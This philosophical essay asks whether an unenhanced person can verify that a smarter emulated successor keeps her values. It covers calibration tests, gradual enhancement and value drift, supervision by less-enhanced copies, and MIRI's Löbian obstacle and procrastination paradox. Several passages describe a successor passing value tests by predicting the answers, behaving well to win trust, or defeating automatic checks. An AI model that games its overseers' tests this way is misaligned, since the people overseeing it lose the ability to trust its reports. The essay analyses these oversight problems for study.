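The successor could not show in the same way that it knew more about what matters, because no event that everyone can observe will show that loyalty to friends was a mistake. Michael Cholbi calls the resulting difficulty the *credentials problem*. People who are not moral experts cannot tell whether someone's advice about a hard case is correct, so they cannot tell who the experts are, and anyone who could tell would not need the advice. Sarah McGrath similarly argues that we can check a weather forecaster against the weather but cannot check a supposed moral expert independently of our own moral opinions. An original could reject a successor that recommended torturing people for fun, since hardly anyone disputes that case, but a successor's good answers to easy questions would not show that it was right about the hard ones.

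The original wants to know whether the successor still agrees with her, as well as which of them is right. The first question is easier for her because she is not a novice about her own values, even if she sometimes misjudges them. Goldman mentions that scientists often rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. The original can do this with any question she understands and has an answer to. The credentials problem returns when the successor answers differently and says it understands more than she does. She can then tell that they disagree, but not which of them is mistaken.

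A person can even tell that two things match without understanding either. A clerk who reads no Greek can compare two copies of a Greek text letter by letter. An engineer could do the same with an emulation's values only if they were all in one file, which is unlikely if Carlsmith is right that human values are a tangle. Even if the files matched, a mind that knows more might apply the same words differently. If both files included a rule against cruelty, and the successor had discovered that insects suffer, it might stop using pesticides on its crops while the original kept spraying hers.

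### What a thousand agreements would prove

The original could use a large test for direct calibration. Suppose she collects many moral and personal questions, draws 1,000 at random, and writes down her answers. The successor then answers the same questions without seeing hers, and the two agree every time.

If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of finding no disagreements in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 0.3 per cent and 1,000 cases, this is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and a higher rate would make it even smaller. If the original finds no disagreements in 1,000 cases, it can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

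Even at this limit, a successor that made 1,000 such decisions a day could disagree with her nearly three times a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, she would need about three million questions, which at five minutes each would take her more than 28 years without sleep. The rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a birthday present or a war.

More seriously, the result holds only for the kind of case she sampled. Moss's pregnant woman could not use the overall odds of a miraculous birth, because for all she knew she belonged to a group with different odds. Similarly, if the original drew her questions from her own life, they would be about loans, family quarrels and votes, and she would learn little about what the successor would do if it controlled a city's water supply. She could add questions about water supplies, but she has never had that kind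 of power, so she might not know her own answers.

The successor might also pass the test without sharing her values. It remembers being her and is much cleverer than she is, so it may be able to predict what she wrote. A con man who has studied a widow's late husband can likewise voice all of the husband's opinions without holding them. The score would then show only that the successor knows her well, which was already clear.

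A perfect score might even be a bad sign, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. Suppose the original would contradict herself on 2 per cent of the questions if asked again a month later. A faithful copy that was no more consistent would then differ from her on about 20 questions out of 1,000. The chance of it differing on none is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. If the successor matched her on all 1,000, it was probably aiming at her answers instead of giving its own.

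She could instead watch what it does when it thinks nobody is checking, or when acting as she would means giving something up. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but a mind far more intelligent than hers might still recognise the test, or might behave well for several years just to gain her trust. If the engineer could record the successor's reasoning and explain it to her, she might learn whether it visited her mother out of love or because it expected someone to check. The engineer would then need to understand how the successor thinks, which may be as hard as the original problem.

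### Questions the original cannot ask

All these tests use questions that the original understands. In 1800 nobody could have asked whether a government should auction radio frequencies. A physicist from the future could have explained the question to an intelligent person of the time, who might then have had an opinion. Similarly, the original may be able to understand some of the successor's new questions once the successor explains them, but she may be unable to understand others even with an explanation.

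Philosophers and decision theorists use the term *awareness growth* for coming to conceive of a possibility that one could not previously describe or assign a probability to. In ordinary learning, a doctor who thinks a rash may be measles or an allergy can run a test and adjust the probability of each. But if the cause is a disease she has never heard of, she has no probability for it to adjust. Awareness can grow when a person divides a familiar possibility into several, as when someone who knows only "snow" learns to distinguish powder from crust, or when she conceives of a possibility outside everything she had considered.

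Some theorists have proposed that when people learn of a new possibility, they should assign it some probability but keep the relative odds of the old possibilities the same. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not generally require this, because the new possibility may affect how likely the old ones seem. Suppose the original thinks her successor is three times as likely to keep a promise to visit her mother as to break it. Then she learns that the successor may split into ten copies, all of which will remember making the promise. This had never occurred to her. Each copy might leave the visit to one of the others, so odds of three to one now seem too high. Her estimates about the successor's ordinary conduct can therefore be wrong because of something she has not yet thought of.

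It would be prudent for her to set aside some probability for "something I have not thought of". But she cannot say how good or bad that something would be, or write a test question about it. No such case could have been in the collection she drew from for the 1,000-question test.

The successor could try to translate its new concerns into terms she knows. But it would have to decide what to leave out, and she could not check the translation against the concerns themselves. A parent who tells a four-year-old that a mortgage is "money we owe for the house" has told the truth, but the child still could not judge whether it was a good mortgage. Minds partway between the two might act as interpreters, if she had reason to trust them.

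### What more time and better tools could fix

Some of these difficulties are practical. With more effort, the original could get better at imagining a life made of familiar parts, and *Learning to Imagine* (Kind 2022) discusses how people might train themselves to do so. With more time she could ask more questions, and with better records she could catch a successor that was only pretending. These improvements would most help her predict what it will do and check whether it still holds the values she can put into words. Nobody knows whether they would ever be good enough to catch a much cleverer mind that wanted to deceive her, but the sceptic's argument doesn't show that they couldn't be.

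Other limits would remain as long as she stayed unenhanced. She could not imagine a feeling unlike any she had ever had, or describe a value that depended on a concept she could not learn. Her predictions would be limited too. A chess amateur can predict that a grandmaster will beat her, but if she could predict every move, she would play as well as the grandmaster. She also could not use tests to decide whether to approve of a change in values when she and the successor disagreed about a hard case, because there is no agreed outcome to test the change against.

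The original can only partly judge whether the successor's values match her own. She can check the values she understands, one by one, and may find that they are all still there. But what a mind does also depends on how much it cares about one thing compared with another. The successor might love the original's daughter exactly as much as she does, and also care a thousand times more about something the original has no concept for. The successor would give the right answer to every question the original could think to ask about the girl. The original would discover the difference only if the two concerns conflicted, and then she would see the successor neglect her daughter for no reason she could understand.

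## Can each self vouch for the next?

The original and her successor have such different minds that she cannot understand why it would neglect her daughter. She might do better to change in small steps. A slightly cleverer self could probably explain its new concerns to her, and she could then approve it or refuse to go on. That self could judge the next one in the same way, and so on until the last self was far beyond the human range. Each self would have vouched for the next, but the original might still be unable to rely on the last.

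### Radical enhancement by moderate steps

A 2023 reply to Agar defends this route under the name *weak transhumanism*. It accepts his reasons for thinking that radical enhancement would be bad for the person who chose it, but points out that they depend on that person being a previously unenhanced adult. Suppose instead that a society enhances its members moderately and finds that they have kept their values. Once the new level of ability is normal, the next generation can go a little further. Eventually people could have abilities far beyond ours without anyone having undergone more than a moderate change.

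Under the proposal, an enhancement must be moderate compared with the person's own starting point, which doctors would measure at age two or later. Later generations would need many enhancements just to reach what had become the normal level, so they would have to receive some before birth or in early childhood, when they have few values to lose. Every generation could vote to stop. If the only possible next step were radical, nobody should take it, except perhaps someone from a community that had refused enhancement who later wanted to catch up. People alive today would gain very little, which will disappoint many transhumanists.

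Under weak transhumanism, no person loses her own values, but the values can still disappear over many generations. The Latin of Roman Gaul similarly turned into French, which Cicero would not have understood, even though children could always talk to their grandparents. Under the proposal, radically enhanced people might take no more interest in our lives than we take in those of *Homo erectus*, and this loss counts as part of progress. An original who wants her successor to share her values cannot accept the loss so easily. An emulation that took every step itself also could not start in infancy, because it would have adult values from the beginning.

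Agar had discussed gradual change years earlier with the philosopher John Danaher. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) quotes Danaher asking why people couldn't move gradually to a radically enhanced state, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar replies that people can have good reason to resist a gradual change. Becoming demented overnight would be terrifying, but someone who expects to become demented over ten years should try to prevent that too.

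The comparison with dementia shows that a bad result is no better for arriving slowly, but it doesn't show that the result of enhancement would be bad. The two cases also differ in a way that helps Danaher. A person with dementia gradually loses the ability to notice what is happening and explain it to her family, while an enhanced person should get better at both. But she would also get better at persuading people that all was well, so her family could not fully trust her explanations.

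Another argument in Agar's letter bears on the first step. He thinks responsible parents should not let an eight-year-old marry, however good her reasons sound, because the adult she will become will know better. Her future self has this authority because she is going to grow up, and most children want to. Agar says adults who expected to undergo radical enhancement should likewise judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves would know. Adults who don't expect it can ignore what an enhanced judge would think of their marriages or their love of Jane Austen. If he is right, an original who commits herself to a hundred steps puts herself in the child's position. She can still refuse to begin, but she has to make that decision when she knows least about where the steps lead.

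### What a hundred small risks add up to

Suppose each of the hundred steps has an independent 99 per cent chance of leaving the original's values intact. The chance that her values survive all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that they survive the whole series, each step would need to be about 99.99 per cent safe.

Making the steps smaller does not necessarily help. If halving the size of a step only halves its risk, she takes twice as many steps at half the risk and is no better off. Smaller steps help if the risk falls faster than the size, for example with its square. Here are both cases, starting from ten steps that each carry a 10 per cent risk:

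| Number of steps | Chance of keeping her values if risk falls in proportion to step size | Chance if risk falls with the square of step size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |

The case for gradual enhancement therefore depends on small changes being disproportionately safe. They may be, because a self that is only a little cleverer can explain itself to the previous self, who can catch a mistake before the next step. But nobody has data on whether they are.

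The steps would probably not be independent either. If one engineer used the same sound method throughout, every step might succeed. With the chance for a single step still at 99 per cent, this would raise the chance of getting through the whole series above 0.37. But the later steps might be riskier, because they would take the emulation into territory nobody had explored. If each of the first fifty steps were 99 per cent safe and each of the last fifty only 95 per cent safe, the chance of getting through them all would be about 5 per cent.

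This arithmetic treats values as either intact or lost, but they would more likely drift by degrees. Suppose each step makes the emulation care 1 per cent less about its friends, and no self can notice a change smaller than 2 per cent. Each self would honestly report that nothing had changed, yet after a hundred steps the emulation would care roughly 37 per cent as much about its friends as the original did. If the small changes went up as often as down, they would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net change of around 10 per cent. The danger comes from a steady push in one direction. For instance, an engineer who kept improving the emulation's concentration might slightly weaken its wish for company each time.

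Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that something similar can happen to a program that improves itself, though their proof concerns tasks rather than values. Suppose a program can do ten tasks correctly but is too slow at all of them, so it scores 0 out of 10 on a timed test. An update makes it quick at one task and breaks another. Its test score rises to 1, but it can now do only 9 of the tasks, even with unlimited time. After five such updates, it scores 5 and can do only 5 tasks. Every update passed the test but made the program worse, even though nobody was trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

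The remedy for unnoticed drift is similar. A carpenter who cuts each board to match the one before will find after a hundred boards that the length has changed, so it is better to measure every board against the first. In the same way, an original self would want someone to compare the hundredth self with her rather than with the ninety-ninth, which requires keeping the original.

### Does approval pass down the line?

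Parfit's young Russian might have approved, at every age, of the man he would be a year later. At 25 he would have approved of himself at 26, when he was only a little less of a socialist, and at 26 he would have approved of himself at 27, but the young man still did not approve of the landowner he became.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives a similar argument that works much better. He imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. It is hard to believe that replacing 1 per cent turns Dave into someone else. If he is the same person after each replacement as he was before it, then the wholly artificial Dave after a hundred months is still Dave. A critic could reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave gradually dies. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, partly because the ordinary replacement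 of matter in our brains might then be gradually killing us too.

Chalmers's argument does not carry over from survival to values. If a is identical to b and b is identical to c, then a is identical to c, but the same does not hold for closeness, since a can be close to b, and b close to c, without a being close to c. In his case each new part also works exactly like the old one, so a hundred replacements do not change how Dave behaves, whereas an enhancement is meant to make the new part work differently.

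Chalmers briefly discusses enhancement. He thinks that if his mind were overhauled one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage, it would be reasonable to hold that he had survived. He may well be right, but a man can survive a religious conversion that changes nearly everything he cares about. The original could likewise finish her hundred steps as the same person and still have lost the values she started with.

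The first self's approval would extend to every later self if the first trusted the second both to act well and to choose a third who could be trusted to do the same, and so on. People rarely trust anyone that much. A woman may trust her doctor with her life but not trust the doctor to choose her stockbroker, and she may have even less confidence in the stockbroker's choice of nanny.

She might instead approve of the procedure and accept whatever self results, provided that each self understood the next and freely agreed to it. Supporters of democracy similarly accept laws they would have voted against. Her position is coherent, but it is different from wanting her values to survive. If she approves of the procedure, she has agreed to accept even a hundredth self that cares nothing for her daughter. To rule that out, she has to set a condition that every self must meet, and someone who still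 cares about the daughter has to check that they do.

### Keeping the first self

Brain emulation makes it possible to keep such a judge. Someone could save the original person before the first step and run a copy of her whenever a new successor needed checking. Because the saved file would not change, she would be the same judge at the hundredth step as at the first.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how researchers could put copies of an emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly, until they clearly understood its loyalties. All later copies of the same saved state would begin with those loyalties. Experience might then change the copies' loyalties, so they could agree to work for a limited time before being deleted and replaced with fresh copies. Many people would regard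 this as a series of deaths. Shulman thinks some would accept it, either because they believed they survived in the other copies or because they cared more about the cause than about themselves, as soldiers sometimes do.

Deleting copies prevents drift by keeping the emulation from learning anything for long. That may suit a guard or an inspector, but it doesn't help someone who wants to become far more intelligent. For enhancement, Shulman describes a process closer to breeding, in which experimenters would try different teaching methods or software changes on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. He expects most software changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. The process would find the rare changes that improved performance, but unless the experimenters also tested for values, it would keep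 a brilliant copy that no longer cared about anyone.

Bostrom discusses a similar strategy in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it *augmentation*. The makers of a powerful mind would start with one whose motives were already acceptable, such as an emulation of a decent person, and make it more intelligent, rather than design good motives from scratch. This has the great advantage that nobody has to write down what a decent person values, but it also means that nobody knows exactly what they are trying to preserve. Bostrom warns that human motives are complicated and poorly understood, and that a large increase in intelligence might corrupt them. He also considers having less enhanced emulations supervise the more enhanced ones, so that at least the supervisors have motives people understand.

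The supervisors best able to understand a successor are also the ones most likely to have changed along with it. Suppose the emulation has reached step 60 and someone has to approve step 61. The self at step 60 can understand the proposal, but it is the product of all the earlier steps. If a flaw entered at step 30, every judge since then has shared it. A fresh copy of the original does not have that flaw, but she may be unable to follow what the self at step 61 tells her.

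The original and the intermediate selves could divide the work. At every step, the original could check whether the emulation still held the values she can put into words, such as looking after her daughter, and stop the process if it did not. The intermediate selves could judge what was new, and each could explain as much as possible to the one before. After passing through sixty selves, though, an explanation might be as unreliable as a rumour that has passed through sixty people. The original could compare it with what other selves told her, but she would have to trust at least some of them.

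Returning to an earlier version is possible only while someone is willing and able to restore it. An emulation could follow the example of Parfit's Russian and leave a backup of itself with a friend, but the friend might have no way to restore it if the emulation's successor ran the company that owned the computers.

An original who stays behind as a judge also goes without the enhancement. Chalmers imagines that someone uploads Dave into a computer without destroying his brain, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave would naturally think that he is the original and should keep Dave's possessions and friends. On one view, which Chalmers considers the optimist's best option, Dave survives as both. But even then, BioDave is no cleverer than before, so a woman who wanted to understand higher mathematics might only get to watch someone who remembers being her understand it.

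Careful checking also takes time, and competitors may not wait. Shulman points out that emulations would be so cheap to copy that their wages could fall to the cost of running them. A small gain in productivity could then determine which emulations earned enough to keep running. Competition could therefore force almost everyone to adopt a software change that made workers more productive, even if it carried some risk of insanity or altered values. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, likewise says that brain emulation is not a stable resting point. It would be sensible for an original to spend a year questioning each successor, but she might not be able to afford the time away from work.

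### Trusting a mind without predicting it

The self at each step has to trust a cleverer one without knowing what it will do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have studied a precise version of this problem in which both selves are computer programs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about a smarter successor *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. They start from the principle that a program cannot predict every action of such a successor, just as the chess amateur could not predict every move of the grandmaster.

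People sometimes trust a machine in this way. The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know what moves it would make against Garry Kasparov. *Vingean reflection*, an introduction to the idea, explains that they could still tell from how it searched for moves that its search was directed at winning and would be effective.

The standard theory of rational choice describes this situation badly. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Such an agent could not know that its future self would choose the best action without knowing which action that was. Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to programs that use formal proofs, because a proof can establish something about every possible action at once. They considered this the best formal model available, though they did not think that real agents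 would rely entirely on proofs.

### How Löb's theorem gets in the way

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a program with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component can suggest a different action if it supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The program checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid. The suggested action can be to rewrite the program itself, which requires the same kind of proof.

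Now suppose the component suggests a successor that is better at finding proofs but otherwise works the same way. Approving it seems obviously right. By reading the successor's code, the program can prove that the successor will depart from the default only when it has a proof that doing so is safe. But to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the program must also assume that whatever the successor proves is true. It cannot check the successor's proofs in advance, because it cannot predict them. And since both use the same proof system, the program has to assume that its own system proves only truths.

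The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this assumption is disastrous. In symbols, with □P for "the system can prove P", his theorem states that if a system can prove □P → P, it can already prove P. Let P be "action 12 is safe", and suppose the system accepts the principle that if it can prove P, then P is true. Logicians know how to build a sentence S that amounts to "if the system can prove S, then action 12 is safe". The system can then reason as follows:

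1. Suppose I can prove S. Then I can prove what S states, namely that if S is provable, action 12 is safe.
2. I can also prove that S is provable, because I can check my own proof of it.
3. Putting these together, I can prove that action 12 is safe.
4. By the principle, whatever I can prove about action 12 is true, so action 12 is safe.
5. I have now shown that if S is provable, action 12 is safe. But that is just what S states, so I have proved S.
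6. Since S is provable, action 12 is safe.

The system never examined action 12, so it could use the same reasoning to prove that any other action was safe, including blowing up the building. A program that trusts its own proofs in general will therefore approve anything, but without that trust it cannot approve a successor that is obviously fine. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the problem arises before any enhancement, because the program cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

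Fallenstein and Soares use an example without formal logic to show what can go wrong when a program trusts its future self too much. The program's goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its future self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. Its future self is in the same position and reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

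### What later work achieved

The simplest way round the obstacle is to let each program trust a slightly weaker one. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of systems weaker than itself. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of a program that starts with a proof system seven levels above ordinary set theory and goes down a level each time it rewrites itself, so it has to stop after seven rewrites. This would be an odd form of enhancement, because each self could trust the next only if the next could prove less.

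They also describe a more promising approach, in which a program can be rewritten endlessly and each version can trust the next, but only about claims that someone could check up to any given time, such as "the program has not destroyed the world by then". Paul Christiano's approach replaces proof with probability, but it runs into a version of the procrastination paradox.

By the time of a later MIRI workshop, researchers had at least two designs that avoided both problems. The workshop write-up, *Vingean Reflection*, lists what these designs still could not do. A program facing a difficult decision could not simply take the action it saw an exact copy of itself choose in the same situation, even if it could prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions. In most designs, a program that proved a claim last week and wrote it in a notebook could also conclude today only that it had proved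 the claim, not that the claim was true. Nik Weaver proposed letting a program act on such a claim without adding it to its beliefs, which solves the notebook problem but not the problem with the copy.

Some recent work aims for less than complete trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and introduces two new logics that avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust over a limited period, because no consistent formal system can fully certify a successor of this kind.

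Moser and colleagues consider the judge's side of the problem and prove that no automatic check that always reaches a verdict can approve every real improvement and nothing else. They construct a program that runs the check on itself, then works well if the check rejects it and badly if the check approves it. Adding randomness to the check does not help. A judge can avoid ever approving a bad update by rejecting everything, or by requiring a proof each time, but she will then miss some good ones.

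They note that the theorem does not cover human judges, because a human is not a program that always halts. An emulated original would be a program, though, and the theorem would apply to her if she had to give a verdict within a fixed time. A successor might even be able to run a saved copy of her to find out what she would approve. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that any particular successor would deceive her. A time limit on acting also blocks the trick in the proof, because a program cannot run the whole check first if the check takes longer than the limit. The judge can then test every candidate properly, but only on what it does within the limit, which is how the program with ten tasks approved five bad updates.

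### Carrying a goal into a new picture of the world

Even a successor that every earlier self could trust might struggle to say what the original self's goal now meant. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagine judging a machine by how much diamond it makes, with diamond defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the machine comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, in which atoms are not small solid balls, someone has to work out what counts as an atom in the new description before the goal means anything.

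Peter de Blanc proposed a method for such cases in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers an agent that describes the world as a set of possible states, values some of them more than others, and then replaces this model with a better one. His method matches new states to old ones in the way that best preserves which states tend to follow which when the agent acts. Each new state then gets the value of the old state it matches. If it matches two old states equally well, one worth 10 and the other worth 0, it gets 5.

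This works well when the new model is a more detailed version of the old one. A traveller who wants to reach the capital still knows where to go when she buys a better map. It is less convincing when the old model contained something that does not exist. Suppose a man has spent his life trying to please the spirit of the river, and then learns hydrology. De Blanc's method might identify the water level as the closest match to the spirit's moods, and transfer the man's devotion to it. He might prefer to give up the devotion, or to decide that he had really cared about his village all along. The method does not establish whether the closest match is close enough. De Blanc observed that people go through such crises too, and suggested finding out how they resolve them.

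### Minds without written goals

All this formal work assumes that someone has written down the agent's goal. Fallenstein and Soares's program can prove that an action is at least as good as the default only because it has a definition of "good" to use in the proof. De Blanc's agent has a number for every state of the world. Human values are probably too complex to write down in either form, and emulating a brain would not change that. The file would describe neurons and their connections but would not define kindness, so an engineer might prove that a new version of the software ran the same neurons faster, but she could not prove that the person would stay kind.

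Human beings also do not reason by formal proof alone, so Löb's theorem does not prevent an original from trusting her successor. People trust their memories and judgment without proving them sound, and they can hold two conflicting beliefs without concluding that everything is true. A woman who reads in her notebook that she has paid the gas bill does not pay it again. This looser kind of trust allows an original to approve a successor, but without the kind of guarantee that the programs were designed to provide.

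The procrastination paradox is a more practical worry, because it depends only on trusting one's later self. Suppose every self in the series means to check thoroughly whether the original's values have survived. Each knows that the next will be cleverer and better at checking, so each sensibly leaves the job to the next, and after a hundred steps nobody has done it. The original could prevent this by deciding beforehand that the process stops at, say, every tenth step until a fresh copy of her has questioned the current self and is satisfied with the answers.
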